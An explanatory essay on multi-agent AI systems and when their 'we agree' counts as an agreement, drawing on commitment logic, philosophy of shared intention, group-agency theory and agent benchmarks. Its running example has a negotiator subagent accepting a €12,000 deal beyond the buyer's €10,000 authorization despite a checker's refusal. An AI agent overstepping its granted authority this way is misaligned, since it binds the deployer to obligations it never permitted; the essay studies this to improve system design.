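# When a system of many cooperating AI agents can be said to have agreed to something

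## What happens inside an agent system when it says "we agree"?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. It reads some text, calls a tool (a search, a file edit, a bank transfer), reads the result and continues. Many AI products now join several agents into one system. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and assembles the result. A handoff is the passing of a task, along with any instructions, from one agent to another. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the system and for whose purposes it acts.

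When such a system negotiates or orders goods, it sends outsiders messages that say "we accept" or "we agree". It is seldom obvious who "we" refers to. One agent wrote the message, but others may have worked on the same deal, known facts the writer didn't, or objected. Whether the message amounts to an agreement, and who then owes what, depends partly on how text moves inside the system and partly on what a promise is.

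### A purchase

Suppose a company lets an agent system do its buying. The system may make purchases up to €10,000, but only the company may sign. The orchestrator assigns three subagents: a negotiator that writes to suppliers, a compliance checker that compares proposed deals with the company's rules, and a payment agent. A supplier quotes €24 a unit for 500 units, or €12,000 in total. The checker rejects the deal. Unaware of this, the negotiator writes to the supplier, "We accept 500 units at €24," and the supplier starts production.

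This outcome can occur simply because a negotiator's instructions left out the limit or a refusal arrived a minute late, without a hacker or a broken model. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case in its benchmark of 600 workplace tasks. The agents must validate pending vendor payments and prepare the batch, but the user has reserved the right to release the money. The tool for releasing it is in the same set as the tools for preparing the batch.

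### Who reads which text

A language model works from its context window, the text available to it at that moment, and each agent in a system ordinarily has its own. What an agent "knows" about a deal therefore depends on which text reached its window.

An orchestrator and its subagents exchange little text. According to the developer kit documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a subagent starts with no record of its parent's conversation. The parent passes it only a single string of text, the prompt, so any decision the subagent has to respect must be in that string. The exception is a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. The subagent may read dozens of files, but only its final message returns, and the parent may summarise that message before a human sees it. By default the subagent works in the background and its report arrives in a later turn.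 SemaClaw, a framework for personal agents, works in much the same way. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the interface as "fundamentally a prompt", and the orchestrator gets the result without the reasoning behind it.

In the purchase, the checker reports its objection to the orchestrator, and the negotiator doesn't learn of it until the orchestrator passes it on, unless the subagents also have a tool for messaging each other. If the negotiator and checker run in parallel, the negotiator can send the acceptance before the objection reaches it.

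Developers deliberately leave some text out of what subagents receive, often with good reason. *AOrchestra* (2026) compares three ways of briefing subagents on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Subagents that received only the instruction lacked clues from earlier steps, while those that received the full context had to work through irrelevant material. Scores were best when the orchestrator selected and compressed the relevant material, though an orchestrator can misjudge what is relevant.

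Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured one such error in *AppSci-Bench*. Their orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and then briefed a coding subagent, which received only what the orchestrator wrote. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the exact name of an input field but didn't pass it on. As a result, one program for reviewing contracts never received the contract it was supposed to review. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 lost the name in none of their 18 relevant builds, while GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest model on this measure, lost it in 8 of 18, so better models evidently help. These errors could be counted because a field name is either present or missing. A spending limit can be passed on in weaker wording, and a search for literal names would not catch that.

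Agents also send text to the wrong reader. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing prompts for a team of subagents. In one scenario with two similar handoffs, the models gave one to the wrong role in 23.7% of cases and the other in 26.6%. They also left out background that a role needed, and the resulting prompt showed no sign of the omission.

A peer network has no agent that supervises all the others. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, peers hand work to one another and any eligible peer may finish the run. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental hybrid for the company's coding agent, in which a lead starts the team and teammates then write to each other directly and claim work from a shared list. Teammates do not receive the lead's conversation history, and an agent that wants to reach everyone must write to each teammate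 separately. Two peers can therefore settle a point without a third having any record of it. A checker in such a team might well send its objection only to the payment agent, because that agent can stop the payment, and the negotiator would carry on.

In a pipeline, components run in a fixed order, and each works on what earlier ones produced. They may be different models, or a mix of models and ordinary code. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, built a pipeline to catch chatbots that promise what they cannot do. A language model extracts the promises from a reply without seeing which tools the chatbot has. Fixed rules then decide whether the chatbot could keep each promise, and another model call answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply. Finally, code combines the results into one label, so no model chooses the label. A buying pipeline would also have a problem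 with order. If the negotiator ran before the checker, the acceptance would go out unchecked, but if the checker ran first, the price it checked might still change.

### Commitment, authorization, refusal

When people say a system "agrees", they may mean any of three acts. A commitment is an obligation that one party, the debtor, owes another, the creditor, to do something once a condition is met. An authorization is permission to do a specified act, given by someone entitled to give it. A refusal is a communicated decision not to do or accept something. In the purchase, the €10,000 allowance is an authorization, "We accept" has the form of a commitment, and the checker's "no" is a refusal.

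The buyer gives the authorization to its own system, and the supplier never sees it. Any commitment is made to the supplier. A buyer can permit a purchase that no agent ever makes. Whether an agent can commit the buyer to a purchase the buyer never permitted depends on whose statements count as the buyer's, which is a matter for the law of authority.

These acts are easy to confuse in messages between agents. In Anthropic's agent teams, a teammate cannot consent on the user's behalf, and the software labels a teammate's message so that the receiving agent can see it came from another Claude session, not the user. But when a teammate submits a plan to the lead for approval, the software approves it on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. The word "approved" can therefore appear in a message when no one has made a decision. This is less of a concern because the teammate's later edits and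 commands still have to pass the ordinary permission prompts.

Silence differs from refusal. *A Commitment-Based Approach to Agent Communication* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2004) describes an agent language in which the recipient of a request can accept it, reject it, simply do what it asks, or let it expire. If the checker had crashed, the purchase would have lacked a clearance, but no agent would have refused it.

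### The parts of a commitment and its life cycle

Computer scientists worked out a precise account of commitments well before language models. Older AI research had used the word for an agent's persistence in its own plans. From the 1990s on, Munindar Singh and Cristiano Castelfranchi treated a commitment as a relation between two parties. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, gave it four places: a debtor, a creditor, something to be achieved, and a context group whose norms apply and which settles disputes. Later versions make the triggering condition explicit:

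C(debtor, creditor, condition, action)

If the condition comes to hold, the debtor owes the creditor the action. One commitment can also serve as the condition of another, and this is what an ordinary quote looks like. The supplier in the example commits itself to deliver once the buyer commits itself to pay on delivery:

C(supplier, buyer, C(buyer, supplier, delivery, €12,000), delivery)

"We accept" is supposed to create the inner commitment. Once that commitment exists, the condition on the supplier's own commitment is met and the supplier owes 500 units, so a sensible supplier starts production. But the inner commitment needs a debtor, someone who owes the money. If there is no debtor, the condition was never met, so the supplier is making goods it does not owe and the buyer does not owe the money.

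Singh (1999) also lists what can happen to a commitment and who can bring it about:

| Operation | Who performs it | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor, by declaring it | "We accept", if this counts as the debtor's word |
| Discharge | The debtor, by doing what it owes | €12,000 reaches the supplier |
| Cancel | The debtor | The buyer's side withdraws |
| Release | The creditor or the context group | The supplier lets the buyer off |
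| Delegate | The new debtor or the context group | A sister company takes over the bill |
| Assign | The creditor or the context group | The supplier passes its claim to a bank |

In the version of delegation that Singh (2019) teaches in *Service-Oriented Computing*, the original debtor "remains ultimately responsible" after delegating. Under that rule, an orchestrator that made a promise would still be responsible for it after handing the work to a subagent.

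Whether a withdrawal breaks a promise depends on its timing. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, call a commitment conditional while its condition is false and detached once the condition is true. Their rules for a bad or early end are short:

- terminated ← released, or cancelled while the condition is false
- violated ← cancelled while the condition is true

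Suppose the buyer writes the next morning, before any units have arrived, that the acceptance was a mistake. The commitment ends without a violation because its condition is still false, although the supplier may already have paid for materials. If the acceptance had been an unconditional promise to pay, the same letter would have violated it. The rules also set no deadline, so if the debtor never cancels and never pays, the commitment stays in the detached state forever. Tang and colleagues fix this by adding a time window within which the debtor must act.

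Singh and Castelfranchi disagree about how a commitment begins. Castelfranchi requires the creditor to accept it first, since otherwise a threat to harm someone would count as a commitment to them. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, holds that the debtor's declaration is enough. He argues that a merchant's offer stands while the customer is still silently considering it, and that a theory requiring acceptance cannot describe that interval. He answers the objection about threats by saying that a malicious party can do harm with or without the creditor's acceptance, and that the creditor can always ignore the commitment or release the debtor. Singh seems to be right about offers that are still awaiting a reply. Their disagreement does not affect the purchase, because the supplier plainly took up the acceptance.

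The debtor, the party that is committed, is harder to identify. In Singh's account, a party becomes a debtor through its own communications, either by speaking for itself or by having earlier said something that lets another agent's words commit it. Tang and colleagues treat it as a standard result that one agent cannot directly commit another. The negotiator's "we" therefore makes nobody a debtor unless an earlier communication gave it that effect. A group can be a debtor, since Singh (1999) counts groups as agents in their own right, but the notation does not specify when a group is the debtor.

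### Promises, forecasts and reports

An agent might say "we will pay on delivery", "payment should clear by Friday" and "we paid on Monday", but only the first is a promise to pay. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) distinguishes practical commitments, which oblige an agent to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, in which an agent takes a position on a fact. The promise is practical. The forecast and the report are dialectical, so the agent answers for whether they are true. If the money doesn't clear by Friday, the forecast was wrong, but the forecast itself doesn't oblige the agent to pay.

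Wording alone does not always show which of these a sentence is. In one of Singh's examples, a stockbroker's price quote reports the price of the last trade, whereas a merchant's quote is an offer to sell, and only trade convention distinguishes the two. Tang and colleagues draw similar lines for chatbots. "I will remind you tomorrow" is a promise, "Reminder set" is a report (a false one if no tool call set it), and "I can set reminders" commits the chatbot to nothing. Text that an agent drafts for a user doesn't commit the agent either. In the purchase, the buyer had reserved the signature, so a draft reading "We accept 500 units at €24" might have been exactly what it wanted, but the text was no longer just a draft once the negotiator sent it to the supplier.

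Handoffs can also turn one kind of statement into another, such as a refusal into a report. If the checker refuses and the orchestrator includes that refusal in a status summary, the next reader sees a report that an objection exists and may weigh it as one consideration among several.

A commitment does not have to match anything in the debtor's mind. Singh notes that an airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats has committed itself to every ticket holder, though it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. Castelfranchi ties commitments more closely to beliefs and intentions. Singh replies that outsiders cannot inspect those states, but they need to be able to tell whether someone broke a promise. A supplier that deals with an agent system also has to judge whether the system kept its promises without seeing its internal states.

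### Agreement inside the system and agreement with the supplier

"The agents agreed" may mean that they agreed with one another or that the system agreed with someone outside it. Either can happen without the other. All four agents could agree that €24 is a good price but never write to the supplier, who would then have no claim on anyone. In the purchase described earlier, the supplier has an acceptance even though the agents disagree with one another.

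Singh allows for both views. A corporation enters into contracts as a single party, but internally it consists of many. He also warns against setting too high a standard for internal agreement. If each agent had to believe that the others believe the same thing, and that the others believe this about each other, and so on without end, agents that exchange messages with no fixed delivery time could generally never agree. Instead, he lets members commit themselves to the team, even if they don't know who the other members are.

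Unanimous agreement among the agents would not give them the buyer's permission either. According to Xu and colleagues, delegation may copy or narrow the authority a user has granted but may never widen it, and agreement among the agents does not count as authorization. If the checker had also approved the €12,000 deal, the purchase would still have exceeded the buyer's limit.

Who, then, agreed to buy 500 units at €24? There are five candidates.

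- The negotiator, which had the price in its window and wrote the words, but has no money of its own to pay with.
- The orchestrator, which set the negotiator its task and was the one agent placed to connect the checker's no with the negotiation.
- The group of agents, in the way that a board can adopt a position that some of its members opposed.
- The deployer, for whose purposes the system acts, who would receive the goods and who had set a limit and reserved the signature.
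- Nobody: the supplier received a sentence in the form of an acceptance, with no debtor behind it.

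## Must every agent intend the agreement for the group to have made it?

The group of agents was one of the parties that might have agreed to buy 500 units at €24. Whether it did depends on what turns the separate acts of a group's members into something they do together. Since the late 1980s, philosophers have mostly approached this question by asking what each member intends. John Searle, Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert gave the best-known answers. All three wrote about people, and they disagree on whether a group can agree to something that one of its members never had in mind.

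### An intention that begins with "we"

Searle imagines people sitting around a park who each run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagines the same people making the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. An onlooker would see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that Searle locates the difference in the dancers' minds. Each dancer runs because of an intention of the form "we are performing this piece", and Searle holds that no combination of "I" intentions amounts to a "we" intention.

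He argues for this with a case about business-school graduates. They have all learned Adam Smith's theory that selfish conduct benefits everyone, so each sets out to do his part in helping humanity by getting rich, and believes that the others are doing the same. The graduates are not cooperating, even though they seem to satisfy an earlier definition by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, which requires a member of a group to intend to do his part, to believe that the conditions for success hold, and to believe that the members mutually believe this.

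A we-intention belongs to one person, and Searle accepts that someone can therefore have one when nobody else is taking part. A man pushing a stalled car can intend "we are pushing the car" even if the person beside him is only stretching, or is a hallucination. If a language model can have a we-intention, the negotiator's "We accept" could express one even when no other agent was involved in the deal. For the group to have agreed, the other agents would need matching intentions, and Searle says little about how members' intentions have to fit together.

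### Plans that fit together

Bratman supplies that part, and he builds it from ordinary intentions. Suppose two people each intend that they paint the house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. They don't yet share an intention to paint it. In outline, Bratman holds that two people share an intention to do something when:

- each intends that they do it;
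- each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and with subplans that mesh, meaning that the two can carry out both sets of details together;
- all of this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

To count as cooperating, they must also respond to each other as they work (he calls this mutual responsiveness) and be ready to help each other. They don't need the same reasons. Members of rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

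In the purchase, the negotiator planned to buy at €12,000 and the checker planned to let nothing through above €10,000. No order satisfies both plans. The agents might still have shared an intention to buy supplies, because Bratman requires only that the parties intend their plans to mesh. Two painters can share an intention to paint while they are still arguing about the colour. But the checker never intended that they buy at this price, so on Bratman's account the agents did not share an intention to accept the offer.

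David Velleman found a difficulty in "I intend that we do it". People can intend only what they take to be theirs to settle, and no single participant settles an act that is really shared. Bratman replies that a person can intend something that depends on someone else if they can reasonably predict that the other will do their part, much as a person can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if the forecast is good. An orchestrator often settles what its subagents do, and the more it settles, the less Velleman's difficulty applies and the less the act is shared.

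### A commitment that nobody can drop alone

Gilbert thinks that accounts built from personal intentions don't adequately explain why people acting together are entitled to rebuke each other. Suppose Jack and Sue are out walking together, and Jack strides ahead so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him. If each had only a personal plan to walk beside the other, it would be hard to say why, since people may change their own plans when they like.

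Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, traces the entitlement to a commitment that people impose on themselves together. In the basic case, each openly expresses readiness to enter the commitment, and it is common knowledge that all have done so. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's", they are committed. Neither can then cancel alone, unless they have some special understanding that allows it. Each also has the standing to demand that the other conform, and to rebuke the other for failing to. A robber with a gun lacks that standing, even if he gets the money he demands.

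Gilbert also describes a non-basic case, in which Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go", and he says "Okay!" If Tom then picks the seaside, he commits both of them, even if the seaside never crossed Jane's mind. In an earlier article, *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), Gilbert holds that an adequate theory must allow people to share an intention without each having a matching personal one. So for Gilbert, a group can make an agreement that some members don't personally intend. Every member must have entered some joint commitment, but one member can fill in the details.

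The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to Gilbert's account. Many critics find its rule that nobody may withdraw alone too strict. The account may also be circular, because expressing readiness to one another already looks like a shared activity. Bratman agrees that shared activity usually brings obligations, but he explains them by an ordinary moral principle, that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created in others. He adds that two people can raid a village together although neither can be obliged to do his share of a crime. Gilbert answers that they do have obligations to each other, but not moral ones. This dispute need not be settled for an order of 500 units, which is not a crime, because both philosophers would expect parties who have openly agreed and relied on each other to owe each other something.

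### Why an agreement might be more than two promises

Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, calls a typical agreement a joint decision and rejects the common view that an agreement is an exchange of promises. In her example, Mike suggests that he walk their dog at three and that Jane feed it at five, and Jane says yes.

Gilbert argues that the duties in some ordinary agreements begin at the same moment, depend on each other and are unconditional, and that no exchange of promises produces all three features. Suppose Mike promises to walk the dog, and Jane then promises to feed it. Mike's duty begins before Jane's and doesn't depend on hers. Suppose instead that each promises to act only if the other does. Their duties then depend on each other, but they are conditional, and if neither acts, neither has broken a promise. A joint decision avoids both problems because Mike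 and Jane adopt the whole arrangement together, and it commits them both at once. Defenders of the older view reply that Gilbert's examples are exchanges only in a thin sense, and that promises properly given in return for each other can constitute an agreement.

The difference would matter to the supplier. Under the rules for conditional commitments described earlier, the buyer could withdraw the next morning without a violation. But if the acceptance completed a joint decision, the buyer could not undo it alone, and the supplier would have standing to object. Gilbert writes about informal agreements and leaves contract law aside, but on this point her account seems closer to how people treat an accepted order.

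She also thinks it plausible that anyone who enters an agreement knows they are doing so. A trickster covers the text of a purchase agreement and gets a woman called Betty to sign it, thinking she is giving an autograph. Betty never decided to buy anything. A subagent whose only task is to forward a sealed attachment is in much the same position if the attachment reads "We accept". The negotiator in the purchase is in a different position, because it had the price in its context window and wrote the words itself.

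### What programmers made of these ideas

People who built multi-agent systems in the 1990s needed conditions that they could turn into code. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, separates a commitment, which is a pledge to do something, from a convention, which is a rule for when to reconsider the pledge and whom to tell. His minimum convention for a joint commitment comes to two rules:

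- If your commitment to the shared goal changes, or your commitment to pursuing it with this team, tell all the other members.
- If another member's commitment changes, work out whether the joint commitment is still viable.

These rules would fit in a prompt. If the checker had followed the first one, it would have sent its objection to the negotiator as well as the orchestrator, though perhaps still too late. Jennings also describes a convention for busy networks that needs fewer messages. An agent that drops a goal as unattainable always tells the agents whose work strictly depends on it, but tells those it merely helps only when the network has spare capacity.

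No convention removes the delay entirely. When one member of a search party finds the lost object, the others don't immediately know that the search is over. Jennings concludes that a team could have a truly shared state of mind only if one common record held everything that any member believed about the task. Singh warned against requiring mutual belief, an endless series of beliefs about one another's beliefs, and teams cannot achieve it when messages may fail to arrive or their timing is uncertain. Real teams can only approximate it, so a strict reading of Bratman's common-knowledge condition would also disqualify many groups of people who work by email.

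Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, follow Bratman closely and do not use we-intentions. In their example of a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. To have what Grosz and Kraus call a SharedPlan, they need a mutually believed recipe, which may be incomplete, and plans for the parts. They also need intentions about both their own parts and each other's. Kate intends to make the appetizer, and she intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. The second intention keeps her from taking the pan he needs, and might lead her to pick up his child so that he has time to cook. She doesn't have to know the details of his recipe.

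Grosz and Kraus differ from an earlier model by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque on what happens when a member gives up. In the earlier model, a member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless becomes committed to telling the whole team. Grosz and Kraus allow a member to leave silently, although its other intentions will often give it a reason to speak. The stricter rule looks safer for a system that sends acceptances to outsiders, because without it an agent may bind someone to a plan that a colleague has abandoned.

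Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge (2004), in *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, let the designer choose how much the members must be aware of. They define five strengths of group commitment. In each of them the plan would in fact achieve the goal, and for every task in it some member has made a commitment to another. The strengths differ in what the whole group believes:

| Strength | That they share the goal | That the plan will achieve it | That someone has taken on each task |
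|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Yes | Yes | Yes, and who |
| Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not who |
| Weak | Yes | No | Yes, but not who |
| Team | Yes | No | No |
| Distributed | No | No | No |

A small firm whose owners plan everything together fits the first row. For the last row, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge describe a group of spies looking for a Mr. X. One mastermind makes the plan and tells each spy only what he needs for his part. The spies may not know the goal or who else is involved.

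### A subagent that sees one instruction

Many subagents work like those spies. Suppose the negotiator's entire prompt is to obtain 500 units from this supplier at the best available price, with no mention of a checker, a payment agent or a limit. The negotiator then fails Bratman's common-knowledge condition because nothing in its context window indicates that other agents exist, not just because messages are slow or unreliable. It therefore can't intend its plans to mesh with theirs.

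Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge reach the same conclusion about the spies. They call the case cooperative problem solving, but say it involves no "real" team and no collective intention. The negotiator resembles an outside contractor in Grosz and Kraus's terms. If Kate and Dan renovate their house and hire someone to redo the floors, the floors are part of their plan, but the contractor does not have to share it.

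Such a subagent could perhaps still have a joint commitment with the orchestrator. The orchestrator proposes a task, the subagent replies or starts work, and each has the other's text. Gilbert argues in her 1993 article that even coerced agreements are agreements and bind the parties, so on her view the lack of a real option to decline would not disqualify the subagent. But these would be separate commitments, each between the orchestrator and one subagent. The negotiator and the checker have expressed nothing to each other, and neither has standing to rebuke the other for not doing its part.

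The case of Jane and Tom suggests how to join the pairs. If every agent had accepted that the orchestrator decides for all of them, and knew that the others had accepted it too, the orchestrator could commit the group to a price that the payment agent had never heard of. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge describe a finite procedure of this sort for collective intentions, in which an initiator persuades each prospective member and then announces that the shared intention is in place. An orchestrator could do this with one round of questions and one announcement. It might not have to name the members, since in Singh's account agents can commit themselves to a team without knowing who is in it.

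The agents in the purchase did none of this. They had not arranged beforehand for the negotiator to decide for them, and the checker had said no, so the acceptance was not a joint act of the agents on any of the three accounts. A group might still hold a position that some members reject, as a board can, but this would come from how the group is organised. Even a perfect joint commitment would have bound only the parties to it, and the company that was supposed to pay was not one of them.

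### Several copies of one model

The four agents may all run on the same model, but that doesn't necessarily make them a single party in which one can speak for another. If they were one agent, there would be no question of agreement among them, because, as Jennings notes, a joint commitment with a single member is just an individual commitment.

The copies are not one agent in the respect that matters for the purchase, because each has its own context window. The negotiating copy's window did not contain the objection that the checking copy had written. For agents to share a state of mind, Jennings required a single record with no private beliefs outside it. Separate windows don't meet that requirement, even if the same model reads them all.

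The copies share their training, so they tend to respond alike to the same text. But like the business-school graduates who had all learned the same theory, or the people in the park who all ran to the same shelter, they can converge without doing anything together. Shared training doesn't make Gilbert's conditions easier to meet either, because a copy that would have said yes still hasn't said it.

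Sameness might help in one way, because Bratman lets a participant rely on predictions about the others, and a copy could be good at predicting what another copy will do. But it would have to know that the other agent is a copy and roughly what text that agent has received, and the negotiator knew neither. A forked subagent comes closer because it starts with its parent's whole conversation. At the moment of the split, both have the same record, including any commitments made so far, and it seems reasonable to treat both as having accepted those commitments. After that, each learns things that the other does not.

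### Whether language models intend anything

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that an AI agent can intend or decide something, which many people would deny. On their view, a language model produces likely text, and its "We accept" no more expresses an intention than a recorded announcement does. If they are right, Searle's and Bratman's accounts do not apply to agent systems. Neither does Gilbert's, because she treats an expression of readiness as an expression of the will.

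One reply is that coordination needs only something that functions as an intention. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, a person's intentions guide what she does, give structure to her desires and make it easier to coordinate with others. For Grosz and Kraus, an agent that intends to do something works out the means, avoids adopting conflicting intentions, and considers helping when a partner's part is in doubt. Whether a language-model agent does these things is an empirical question. If a buying agent keeps to a plan over many steps and turns down offers that would wreck it, its colleagues can rely on the plan without settling whether the agent has a mind.

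This reply seems right about coordination, but Jennings points out that behaviour seen from outside generally can't show whether agents coordinated, and he uses Searle's park as an example. Engineers are better placed than the onlooker in the park, because they can read the agents' messages and rerun the system with one message removed. If the negotiator writes the same acceptance whether or not it receives the checker's objection, the two were not coordinating on the acceptance.

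The functional reading leaves out obligation. One can see the gap in the definition that Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge give of a commitment by agent *i* to agent *j* to do α:

COMM(i, j, α) ↔ INT(i, α) ∧ GOAL(j, done(i, α)) ∧ C-BEL{i, j}(INT(i, α) ∧ GOAL(j, done(i, α)))

The formula means that *i* intends to do α, *j* wants *i* to have done it, and the two have a common belief that this is so. Suppose a man intends to mow his own lawn, his neighbour wants him to, and they have a common belief that this is so. The formula holds, but the man does not wrong his neighbour if he spends the afternoon indoors instead. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge say that they set obligation aside, and that may do no harm when designing a team of programs.

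An agent's standing matters once someone wants to hold the team to its word. If the checker writes "Stop" and the negotiator stops, the message worked, but a robber's demand for money also works, and the robber has no right to the money. A record of who complied with whom therefore can't establish whether the checker was entitled to stop the deal. Similarly, the supplier could know exactly how the four agents coordinated and still not know who owes it the €12,000.

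## When do many agents count as one that can hold a position?

A company can hold a position that some of its directors voted against, and outsiders can hold the company to it. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit worked out what a group needs to hold a position in this way. They start from how the group behaves as a whole and how its rules combine the members' views, whereas theories of shared intention start from what each member has in mind.

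### What a group agent needs

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent must meet, whether it is a person, a robot or a firm:

- It has states that represent how things are (its beliefs).
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals).
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

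Many groups that act together don't meet these conditions. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation has standing procedures for deciding what to do in different situations, and they survive changes of staff. An agent team assembled for one order and then dissolved is rather like the beach group, while a buying system with rules for handling any quote is closer to the corporation.

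Pettit also requires the members to go along with the procedures knowingly, though not necessarily willingly. He is writing about people, and he contrasts them with ants, whose colonies pursue goals without any ant knowing it. A subagent that knows it is one of three reviewers whose votes decide a purchase seems to meet this requirement, while one that receives a single question with no context is more like an ant.

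### Three reviewers and one purchase

Suppose the company replaces its compliance checker with three reviewing subagents. The system may accept a quote only if the supplier is reliable and the price is within budget. Both are matters of judgement here, because the budget depends on what other orders will cost this quarter. The reviewers vote:

| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price within budget? | Should the system accept? |
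|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority inconsistently holds that both conditions are met and that the system should reject the quote. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If the supplier asked why the system had rejected the quote, the system could not give a reason that a majority of its reviewers accepted.

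Three common ways of reaching a decision avoid the contradiction, but they don't all give the same answer.

- **Premise-based:** the reviewers vote only on the two conditions, and the system derives the decision from the results. It accepts.
- **Conclusion-based:** the reviewers vote only on the purchase. The system rejects.
- **Orchestrator decides:** the orchestrator reads the three reviews and makes its own judgement. It accepts if it agrees with A, and rejects if it agrees with B or C.

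Under the premise-based procedure, the group buys the goods although two of the three reviewers are against it. It can even buy goods that all the reviewers would reject. If there is a third condition, that delivery will be on time, and each reviewer doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, although no reviewer thinks all three are met. Because a group can hold a view that none of its members holds, List and Pettit say that a group agent has to develop "a mind of its own".

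The conclusion-based procedure follows the majority on the purchase, but it gives the system no view on the supplier or the budget. If the same supplier returns with a lower price, the system has no earlier judgment on either question to reason from.

Letting the orchestrator decide is an old idea. Pettit finds it in Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group could act as one by authorising a single spokesperson. The spokesperson's statements settle what the group thinks, rather than report a view it already has, because the members have agreed to follow them. But Pettit warns that the result may be just one powerful agent with helpers. If so, the orchestrator agreed to the purchase, not the group.

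A deciding agent may also weigh its advisers' views badly. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) gave eight language models 2,400 workplace requests based on accident investigations and similar records. The models had to comply, refuse or escalate the request to a higher authority. An agent judging alone escalated 3.79% of the requests that it should have either complied with or refused. When three specialists advised a final decision-maker, that figure rose to 28.27%, and overall accuracy fell from 59.13% to 55.48%. A single dissenting specialist could change the outcome, but the direction of the change varied with the model. All three specialists were assigned to look for problems, which probably explains part of the rise in escalation. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

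Pettit's remedy is a straw vote. The members vote on one question at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. If a new result conflicts with earlier ones, they reopen the matter and give up one of the conflicting votes. The three reviewers would reject the purchase, notice the conflict, and have to change their collective view of the supplier, the budget or the purchase. If nobody gives way, they have failed to become a group agent. An agent system that used this method would need to store the positions it had already taken.

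### Why no simple voting rule works

The trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, for linked questions like these, no rule for combining individual judgements can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every consistent set of individual views.
- It counts all the voters equally.
- It settles each statement only by the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
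- It gives the group a view on every question, and those views are consistent.

The reviewers' votes show why. Two reviewers believe the supplier is reliable, two believe the price is within budget, and two believe the system should not buy. Under a rule that counts voters equally and treats statements alike, the group must therefore adopt all three statements or none. If it adopts all three, it contradicts itself. If it adopts none, it must adopt their opposites, because it has to take a view on every question. It would then hold that the supplier is unreliable, the price is over budget and the system should buy, which also breaks the rule for accepting quotes.

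Every workable procedure gives up one of the conditions. The premise-based procedure treats the decision differently from the reasons for it. The conclusion-based procedure leaves some questions unanswered, and an orchestrator that decides alone does not count the voters equally. A designer might also try to avoid conflicting votes by giving three copies of one model the same text in their context windows. A unanimous panel can't produce the dilemma, but three votes that always match provide little more information than one.

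### Holding a group or a machine responsible

List thinks that group agents and AI systems raise the same problem, because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people. He describes a group agent as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. A system of many AI agents could be both a group agent and an AI system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form group agents in List and Pettit's sense, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members.

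List's main concern is what he calls a responsibility gap. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts found nobody legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that holding the company itself responsible could have filled the gap. A gap is not enough by itself, though, since a hurricane also does damage for which nobody answers. He therefore sets three conditions that an entity must meet before anyone can properly hold it responsible:

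- **Moral agency:** it can judge whether its options are right or wrong, and act on those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it can choose between the options.

A buying system could meet the knowledge condition as a group even though the negotiator alone doesn't, because the checker's objection was somewhere in the system. The case for control looks weaker, because the group has little control over what it tells outsiders if one agent can send an acceptance before another agent's objection arrives.

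List concludes from these conditions that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or someone who legally represents it, is fit to bear responsibility for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, disputes this rule but not the three conditions. It argues that a medical AI might diagnose better than doctors long before anyone can build moral judgement into it, and that a ban would harm patients. Making a person pay instead would be unfair if, as List supposes, that person is not fully to blame. Some members of a corporation have accepted responsibility for it, but an AI tool that changes after its sale has no obvious counterpart to them. The comment suggests that a no-fault insurance fund could compensate the victims.

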